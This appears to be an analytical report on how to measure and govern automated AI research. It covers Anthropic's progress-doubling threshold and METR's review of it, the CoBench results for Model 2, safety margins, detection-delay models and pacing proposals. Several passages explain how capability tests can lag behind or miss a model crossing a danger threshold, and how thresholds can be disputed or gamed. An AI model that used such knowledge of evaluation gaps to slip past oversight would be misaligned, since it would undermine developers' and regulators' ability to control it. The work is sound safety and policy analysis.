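METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on November 5, 2026. Its evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee commenting on her colleagues' report, wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz).

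These views are compatible. Cotra was judging the situation in November, with several more months of progress and newer internal models to consider. The policy also lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed, and in a November 10 filing Anthropic treated the threshold as met on that basis. The acceleration test concerns the company's whole research effort, so Anthropic could meet it and still judge that no single model, including Claude Mythos 5.2, could replace its researchers.

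The disagreement was partly about whether the threshold's exact wording matters. Mowshowitz expects developers to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it technically hasn't. He would rather they kept to what they had written, because people in a hurry to release a model are good at finding reasons why a commitment shouldn't apply. Anthropic revised this threshold in both April and July, and its explanation of the July change is reasonable. But revising a threshold a week before the date of the models it will apply to makes the result less convincing to anyone who already distrusts the company.

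### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour speedup

Cotra also calculated that doubling the overall rate of progress corresponds to speeding up research labour roughly tenfold. Anthropic's example of effective scale-up shows how one can arrive at a number that sounds so high.

In a normal year, computing power and software each supply half of the progress. METR found that growth in training compute had not sped up. If computing power therefore still supplies half a normal year's progress, software must supply 1.5 years' worth instead of 0.5 for the total to double, so software progress must triple. In the policy's example, software would have to improve 27-fold in a year while computing power grew 3-fold.

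Tripling software progress takes more than three times as much labour, because researchers share a limited number of chips and duplicate one another's work. If the rate of software progress rises with the square root of labour, tripling it takes nine times as much. The general formula is

labour speedup = ((*g* − *k*) / (1 − *k*))<sup>1/*λ*</sup>

where *g* is the overall acceleration, *k* the share of normal progress that comes from compute, and *λ* the exponent on labour, which is 0.5 for a square root. The answer is very sensitive to all three:

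| Overall acceleration | Share from compute | Exponent on labour | Software progress rises | Labour speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| 2 | 25% | 0.5 | 2.3-fold | 5-fold |
| 2 | 75% | 0.5 | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 3-fold | 4-fold |
| 2 | 50% | 0.3 | 3-fold | 39-fold |
| 1.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 2.8 | 50% | 0.5 | 4.6-fold | 21-fold |

The last two rows use the ends of METR's confidence interval. Using 1.4, the estimate based on all developers, would give a labour speedup of only about 3-fold.

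The calculation also attributes all of the acceleration to AI, though some of the extra labour may come from additional staff. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, its contribution falls from 9-fold to between 5-fold and 7-fold, depending on whether one counts the other causes before or after it.

A tenfold speedup is also hard to reconcile with what people at Anthropic report about their work. If researchers kept the same mix of tasks, AI would have to eliminate at least 90% of the original working time, yet Claude led only 26% of the work in August and could not handle the most important parts of training alone. Perhaps easier coding lets researchers work so differently that the old mix of tasks is irrelevant. Labour may instead matter more than a square root implies, in which case a smaller speedup would be enough. Or AECI may be rising faster than general ability, since it measures well-specified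 tasks and many of its benchmarks are close to saturation. METR considers the link between such tasks and broader real-world ability uncertain.

The arithmetic is still useful as a warning against equating "twice as fast" with "AI doubles what a researcher gets done", because under most of these assumptions, doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the labour. For the same reason, further acceleration takes much more labour. Going from 2 to 3 times the normal pace would raise the required labour speedup from 9-fold to 25-fold.

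### Model 2

The August risk report disclosed a system that Anthropic calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it appears more powerful than the company's best Mythos model and that Anthropic has no plan to release it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and noticeably better for internal use, but saw no jump like the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

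Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on AECI. Anthropic's record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. At that rate, a 1.5-point gain takes less than six weeks, and at 1.9 times that rate it takes about three weeks.

It did much better on CoBench, Anthropic's test of whether a model could substitute for its researchers. CoBench takes problems that came up inside the company and were eventually solved by staff, and measures how many the model can trace to their root cause. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably.

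| Model | CoBench |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's bar for full substitution | 85% |

Model 2 therefore covered more than a third of the distance from Mythos 5 to the bar, though its score on the general index was almost the same. Mowshowitz suspects that the AECI score understates Model 2's ability, because Anthropic built the model for internal work and may not have bothered to train it in many general skills. If so, the index measures Model 2's average ability correctly, but that average includes skills that have little to do with AI research.

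The comparison with Mythos Preview is harder to interpret because the problems that model handled reliably were left out. This removes its easiest successes and may be why the newer Mythos 5 doesn't beat it. Diagnosing a known fault is only part of research. Someone had already noticed each problem, decided that it mattered and found a solution, so a model could reach 85% without being able to choose a good research direction. Anthropic's bar is a judgement about what such a score would imply, and CoBench alone can't establish that a model could replace the research staff.

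Model 2 shows why Anthropic needs both tests. A model that specialises in AI research can move towards replacing researchers without adding much to the slope of AECI until the models it helped to build are finished. Conversely, many small improvements in research tools could double the slope even if no model came close to 85% on CoBench.

### How much a factor of two means

The feedback model has a real boundary, but it depends on *r*, compute and the work that AI can't do, not on the current rate of progress. One company could reach 2.2 times its normal pace and then slow down because it ran short of chips. Another could be at only 1.6 times, with each new generation of models speeding up the next. The second company would be closer to runaway progress, but only the first would have doubled its rate. Anthropic's definition partly allows for this by requiring that the trend point to even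 greater acceleration. That requirement is the most important part of the definition, and the hardest to check because it is a forecast.

Anthropic treats a doubling of the rate of progress as a possible early warning. According to Mowshowitz, it is most concerned about an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a single year. On a logarithmic scale, the lower end of that range is not very far from the threshold. If a normal year brings a 9-fold scale-up, a thousandfold is about 3.1 normal years of progress and ten-billionfold is about 10.5. METR would not have been surprised to find that Anthropic was already moving at 3 times its earlier rate. The warning would come earlier with a slower baseline, since a thousandfold would be about five normal years of progress if a normal year brought only a 4-fold scale-up.

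A slope also takes time to measure. Suppose a developer finishes a model every two months, progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, and individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. The 95% interval for the acceleration would run from about 1.2 to 2.8 after six months, and from about 1.7 to 2.3 after a year. These intervals assume the old slope is known exactly, and would be wider if it weren't. If the true acceleration is exactly 2, half of all estimates will fall below the threshold of 2, however much data the developer collects.

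A developer can shorten the delay by testing unfinished models, or by watching earlier signs such as how much research is led by AI. Anthropic can also act on what it expects, as it did in November. Outsiders have to wait until a developer gives someone access. METR published its view of the July 15 models 16 weeks after that date. A developer gaining 28 points a year would gain almost nine points in that time.

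## Using an index and thresholds together

The distance between two milestones on a general capability index connects the two measures of takeoff speed, the slope of the index and the time between the milestones:

time between milestones = distance in points / points gained per year

At 15 points a year, models take 8 months to get from one milestone to another 10 points higher, and 2 years to reach one 30 points higher. Two people watching the same steady progress could therefore disagree about whether takeoff is fast only because they chose different milestones.

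### Choosing a measure of takeoff

Each new model adds evidence about how fast the capability index is rising, but that rate doesn't show what models can do. Milestones do, but forecasters can't measure the time between two milestones until models have reached both. They can estimate it earlier if they know where the milestones lie on the index. Suppose they place two milestones 10 points apart, but each position could be off by 5 points in either direction. The true distance could then be anywhere from 0 to 20 points, so if the index rises 15 points a year, models could reach the second milestone up to 16 months after the first, or at the same time.

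Christiano measured takeoff by how quickly world output doubles. Output reflects the effects of AI on the whole economy, and statisticians already measure it, so no new test is needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objected to this measure in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argued that the most important point in time is when people lose the chance to prevent a catastrophe, which could happen before AI has much effect on output. For example, an AI that a company uses only for its own research might add almost nothing to output while bringing far more powerful systems closer.

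The AI Futures Project instead uses milestones in the automation of work. Lifland (2026) describes two in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best humans at AI research and fully automates it. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. Research automation is worth watching because it could make takeoff fast while GDP still looked normal. However, someone has to judge when an AI matches the best researchers, and even a test built from Anthropic's own research problems can't establish that.

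Forecasters who follow both the index and the milestones can notice when the two are inconsistent. If the index keeps rising by 15 points a year but research milestones arrive faster than expected, the index may not measure some abilities that matter for research.

### A general score as a screen

For safeguards, a general score is most useful for deciding which models need expensive tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the best, uses general scores in this way. A developer can treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk, without the full set of tests, if it meets three conditions:

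- It scores below a set limit on every one of several general benchmarks. The limits are lower than the scores of the best models of early 2024.
- It scores well below those models and human experts on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
- Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If a model fails any of these conditions, the developer has to run the more expensive tests. Requiring a low score on every benchmark is stricter than requiring a low average, because a model that is excellent at programming and poor at everything else could have a low average.

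The limit should be further below the danger threshold when the general score tracks the dangerous ability less closely. Suppose the correlation is 0.9, index scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and half of the models that score 160 have crossed the danger threshold. If the scatter follows a bell curve, about 2% of models at 150 have also crossed it, and about 0.1% of models at 145. A regulator who exempted 50 models at 150 should expect to miss one dangerous model, or about eight if the correlation were 0.7.

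The limit also has to stay fixed while the best models improve. If a regulator exempts every model at least 20 points behind the record, and the record rises by 14 points a year, in 17 months the exemption will cover models as good as today's best. METR's template avoids this by comparing models with models from early 2024.

A screen like this can fail when a model is specialised. An AI that designs proteins may score zero on a general benchmark because it can't answer questions in English. METR warns that biological design tools may need tests beyond those in the template. The screen can also fail when users add tools, so METR wants developers who test models on agentic work to try several kinds of supporting software, train the model to use tools, and read the transcripts for simple failures.

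Cheap hazard tests and general scores can each flag models that the other misses. A model whose developer filtered biology out of its training data may do badly on the hazard tests but be able to relearn the material quickly. It would still qualify for further testing because of its high general score. A specialised hacking model may have a low general score but score high on the hazard tests.

A model that scores above the limit isn't necessarily dangerous. Benchmark results alone don't reliably predict real-world risk, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". A general score is more useful for identifying models too weak to be dangerous than for judging whether strong ones are.

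### How much margin to leave

A developer should start work on safeguards at an early-warning level, far enough below the danger threshold to allow for progress before the next test, the time it takes to build safeguards, errors in measurement, and abilities that the tests didn't bring out:

margin = *g* × (*T*<sub>test</sub> + *T*<sub>build</sub>) + *e* + *u*

Here *g* is the rate of progress in points a year, *T*<sub>test</sub> is the time between tests, and *T*<sub>build</sub> is the time needed to build safeguards, both in years. The terms *e* and *u* are the allowances for measurement error and undiscovered ability. The table gives an invented example at two rates of progress.

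| Reason for the margin | Assumption | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress before the next test | Tests every 3 months | 3.5 | 7 |
| Progress while safeguards are being built | 6 months | 7 | 14 |
| Measurement error | Standard deviation of 2 points, 95% confidence | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Undiscovered ability | Better tools add 3 points | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 16.8 | 27.3 |

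If the danger threshold were 180, the early-warning level should be about 163 for the slower pace and 153 for the faster one. If a developer chose 163 and progress then doubled, it would have only about four and a half months to test and build safeguards, instead of nine. Measuring the slope is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about thresholds. With a large margin, though, the developer may build safeguards more than a year before anyone needs them.

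METR's template has developers publish two sets of scores for each dangerous capability. If a model scores below the lower set, the developer is confident that it lacks the capability. The higher set is the developer's best estimate of how a model with the capability would score. The gap between the two sets is in effect a safety margin.

The template also calls for new tests at least every six months, and whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) is four times that of the last model tested. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold, so a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months and the six-month rule would apply first. If progress were twice as fast, the same increase would take less than four months. Unlike a fixed schedule, a rule based on compute therefore makes tests more frequent when progress speeds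 up.

Undiscovered ability is the hardest part of the margin to estimate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour evaluators find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and that current tests generally can't rule out a harmful capability. The three points in the example are therefore a guess, and a developer who has barely tried to draw out a model's abilities should use a larger number.

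### How late the tests may be

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how long tests take to reveal that AI has crossed a threshold. They put danger on a single scale and suppose that tests for each level of danger may or may not detect it. If AI has actually reached level *y* and the danger threshold is at *y*\*, then

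chance of having missed the crossing = exp(−∫<sub>*y*\*</sub><sup>*y*</sup> *r*(*u*) d*u*)

where *r*(*u*) is the sensitivity of the tests at danger level *u*. If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the chance of a miss is e<sup>−*k*(*y* − *y*\*)</sup>. It shrinks as AI moves further past the threshold, because more tests can reveal the danger.

In the main example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI gains one level per time step. The example compares good tests (*k* = 2) with tests a quarter as sensitive (*k* = 0.5). In a variation, testers have done little work on dangers above level 6, and sensitivity there falls to 0.1.

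| Tests | Average delay | Chance of missing the crossing entirely | Chance of a miss with little testing above level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 steps | Less than 0.01% | About 10% |
| A quarter as sensitive | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% | About 40% |

With little testing above level 6, the average delay for the less sensitive tests falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because testers never find many of the crossings that they would otherwise have found late. The average includes only crossings that testers eventually detect, so the drop is not an improvement.

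A safety margin also has to cover delays longer than the average. The chance of having detected the crossing reaches 95% when AI is about 3/*k* levels past the threshold, which is 1.5 levels with the more sensitive tests and 6 with the less sensitive ones. If each level takes three months, the less sensitive tests detect the crossing in less than five months on average, but take a year and a half to reach a 95% chance of detection.

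Bova and colleagues chose these numbers as illustrations, and their model assumes that tests never give false alarms and that all dangers fit on one scale. Still, based on the results, they recommend dividing a limited testing budget between tests near the current level of AI and tests for severe dangers. Evaluators who work only on the first kind may miss AI crossing the danger threshold, while those who work only on the second won't notice AI approaching it. Bova and colleagues also warn that danger may follow an S-shaped curve as general ability rises, in which case tests that had kept up for years could suddenly fall behind.

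### From test scores to a probability of harm

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the security company Irregular, proposes a way to judge from test results whether a model poses a particular threat. Evaluators give the model tasks of increasing difficulty and find the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a set figure, such as 10%. They then compare that level with the abilities an attack would need. An attack may be possible in several ways, and the model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements for any one of them.

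A 10% cutoff suits an attacker who can try many times, though it may look low. A higher cutoff would make more sense for an attacker with only one attempt.

This method still gives a yes or a no. Risk models from SaferAI, a research organisation, estimate probabilities instead. In the pilot study, Murray and colleagues used Cybench tasks to ask experts about a criminal group creating malware. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve these tasks.

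The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. They thought the models of the time raised it to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. Only seven people answered every question, and they disagreed widely. The best models are now close to the top of this curve, which can't be used to distinguish a model slightly better than a human hacker from one that is far better.

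Malware is also only one step in an attack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of attack from start to finish. For each type, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each attacker tries, the chance of success and the damage, first without AI and then with AI at different levels of ability. They repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and combined them to estimate a range of possible damage per year.

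In seven of the nine cases, AI available at the time increased the estimated risk. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase. Several modest increases can combine into a large one because the factors multiply. If AI raised each of the four by 50%, expected damage would rise about fivefold.

According to Murray and colleagues, the method requires many estimates because a single risk model often has tens of quantities, and experts must estimate each one at every level of AI ability. Nine human experts therefore worked on only one type of attack, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates for the rest. The language models' probability estimates mostly matched the humans', but their estimates of the number of attackers or the damage were often lower. They also expressed less uncertainty than the humans did, especially about very capable AI.

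The human estimates varied more as the tasks got harder, and the hardest tasks are the most relevant to a danger threshold. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

There is still a good case for risk modelling. When a developer adds safeguards because a model passed a capability test, nobody has measured the risk, so nobody can calculate how much the safeguards reduced it or whether they were enough. A risk model at least lets people see which assumption they disagree about. Two experts who agree on a model's hacking ability may find that they disagree about how many criminals would use it.

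### One trigger or graded safeguards

A single trigger is easy to understand, and outsiders can ask whether a model crossed it and whether the developer did what it had promised. But a small difference in a score can have large consequences, which gives the developer a reason to dispute the result or to adjust the model or the test. One such dispute was over whether Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled or had risen only 1.97-fold.

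Graded safeguards become stricter as capability rises. Suppose one rule delays the public release of any model that scores 160 or more on a hacking index by 90 days, to give defenders time to prepare. A second, graded rule adds 9 days of delay for every point above 155, up to 90 days at 165. A developer that gets its model's score down from 160.5 to 159.5 avoids the whole delay under the first rule, but shortens it by only 9 days under the graded rule. An honest measurement error of the same size at that point on the scale would likewise change the delay by 9 days instead of 90.

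But the graded rule gives every developer whose model scores between 155 and 165 a small reason to understate the score. It is also harder to enforce, because a regulator has to establish the score and not just which side of a line it falls on. If the rule used the ECI, a model's legal obligations could change after its release without any change in the model, because Epoch AI refits the index when it adds models or tests.

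The better choice also depends on how steeply risk rises with the score. If risk rises gradually from 155 to 165, increasing the delay gradually makes sense. But if it rises as steeply as in the invented attack, which succeeds half the time at 160, the graded rule delays a model at that score by only 45 days. A single trigger with a good safety margin, such as 155, protects better against a steep risk because it imposes the full 90 days before the steep part of the curve begins.

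Many proposals compromise by using several levels. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a Chinese commentary on recursive self-improvement, suggests five:

| Level | Role of AI in improving AI | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary research assistance | No additional restrictions |
| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and saved logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes to the system's structure | Limits on resources and permissions, compulsory outside tests |
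| 4 | Does most of the research and development | Special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development; top-level security and international evaluation for any experiment |

These levels have four boundaries, so people would have more chances to dispute them than a single trigger, but less would be at stake in each dispute. Like Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, the levels also depend on how a company uses an AI system, not on the system's general score.

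### Proposals for slowing automated research

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, bases its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* on the view that self-improvement will probably come from many compounding changes to models, tools and the ways people combine them, not from one breakthrough. The institute found no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause. It plans to work with developers and governments to identify usable thresholds.

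Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also sees a spectrum, from using AI to filter training data to letting AI build its successors with no human involvement. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower capability gains so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined possible legislation, including a "speed limit". After developing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it could get longer over time.

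The simple feedback model of automated research gives a generous estimate of how much delay such a wait could cause. With *r* at 2, the first ten doublings of software quality take 20 months. If all research stopped for two months after each doubling, they would take 38 months. In practice, research would continue with the previous AI model, so the delay would be shorter. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because the previous AI model is only slightly worse than the new one.

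Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about 2 months and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months. The time between these milestones would grow by roughly 1.5 to 3 months, so takeoff would be later and slightly slower. These are uncertain medians for a wait that starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, however small.

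That assumption matters because Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose a regulator defined "significantly greater" as a gain of three index points over the best model already in use for research. A company that improved its models two points at a time would never have to wait. The regulator could instead compare each model with the best one in use 60 days earlier, which would limit progress in the models used for research to about 18 points a year. But three points is within the usual uncertainty of a single ECI score, so companies and regulators would often disagree about whether a model had exceeded the limit.

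A general index could also miss the models that matter most. Anthropic's Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5 but did much better on CoBench. A rule that required a wait after a large gain on either the general index or a test of research ability would cover both broad and specialised improvements.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable, rather than measuring capability itself. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year. A regulator could raise or lower the cap gradually. But the auditors would have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, and companies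 would have a strong incentive to label as much of their research as possible as safety.

Westover (2026) argues against relying on danger thresholds at all in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Waiting until a model seems too dangerous to use is like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may be weaker than expected. Perfect tests of whether a model was safe to release also wouldn't stop someone from stealing the methods used to build it. As a temporary measure, Westover suggests barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or restricting the computing power they spend on that research.

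A larger safety margin would partly answer the point about brakes, but it wouldn't prevent theft. Westover acknowledges the opposite danger, that a pause might last too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first. Amodei gives a similar reason for opposing a general pause. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three American bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) as ways to slow or restrain China.

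People who want to slow AI development may disagree about what to slow. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability arrive. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defines it as choosing how fast development proceeds. A policy could meet one definition but not the other. If companies kept to 14 index points a year until they were just below a dangerous level and then stopped for a year, they would delay the dangerous systems without slowing the development of earlier ones.

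Amodei and Mowshowitz both think companies should remain liable even if they comply with whichever rule legislators choose, though neither thinks liability is enough by itself. Keeping companies liable would reduce one weakness of triggers, because a company whose model scored just below the threshold could still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.
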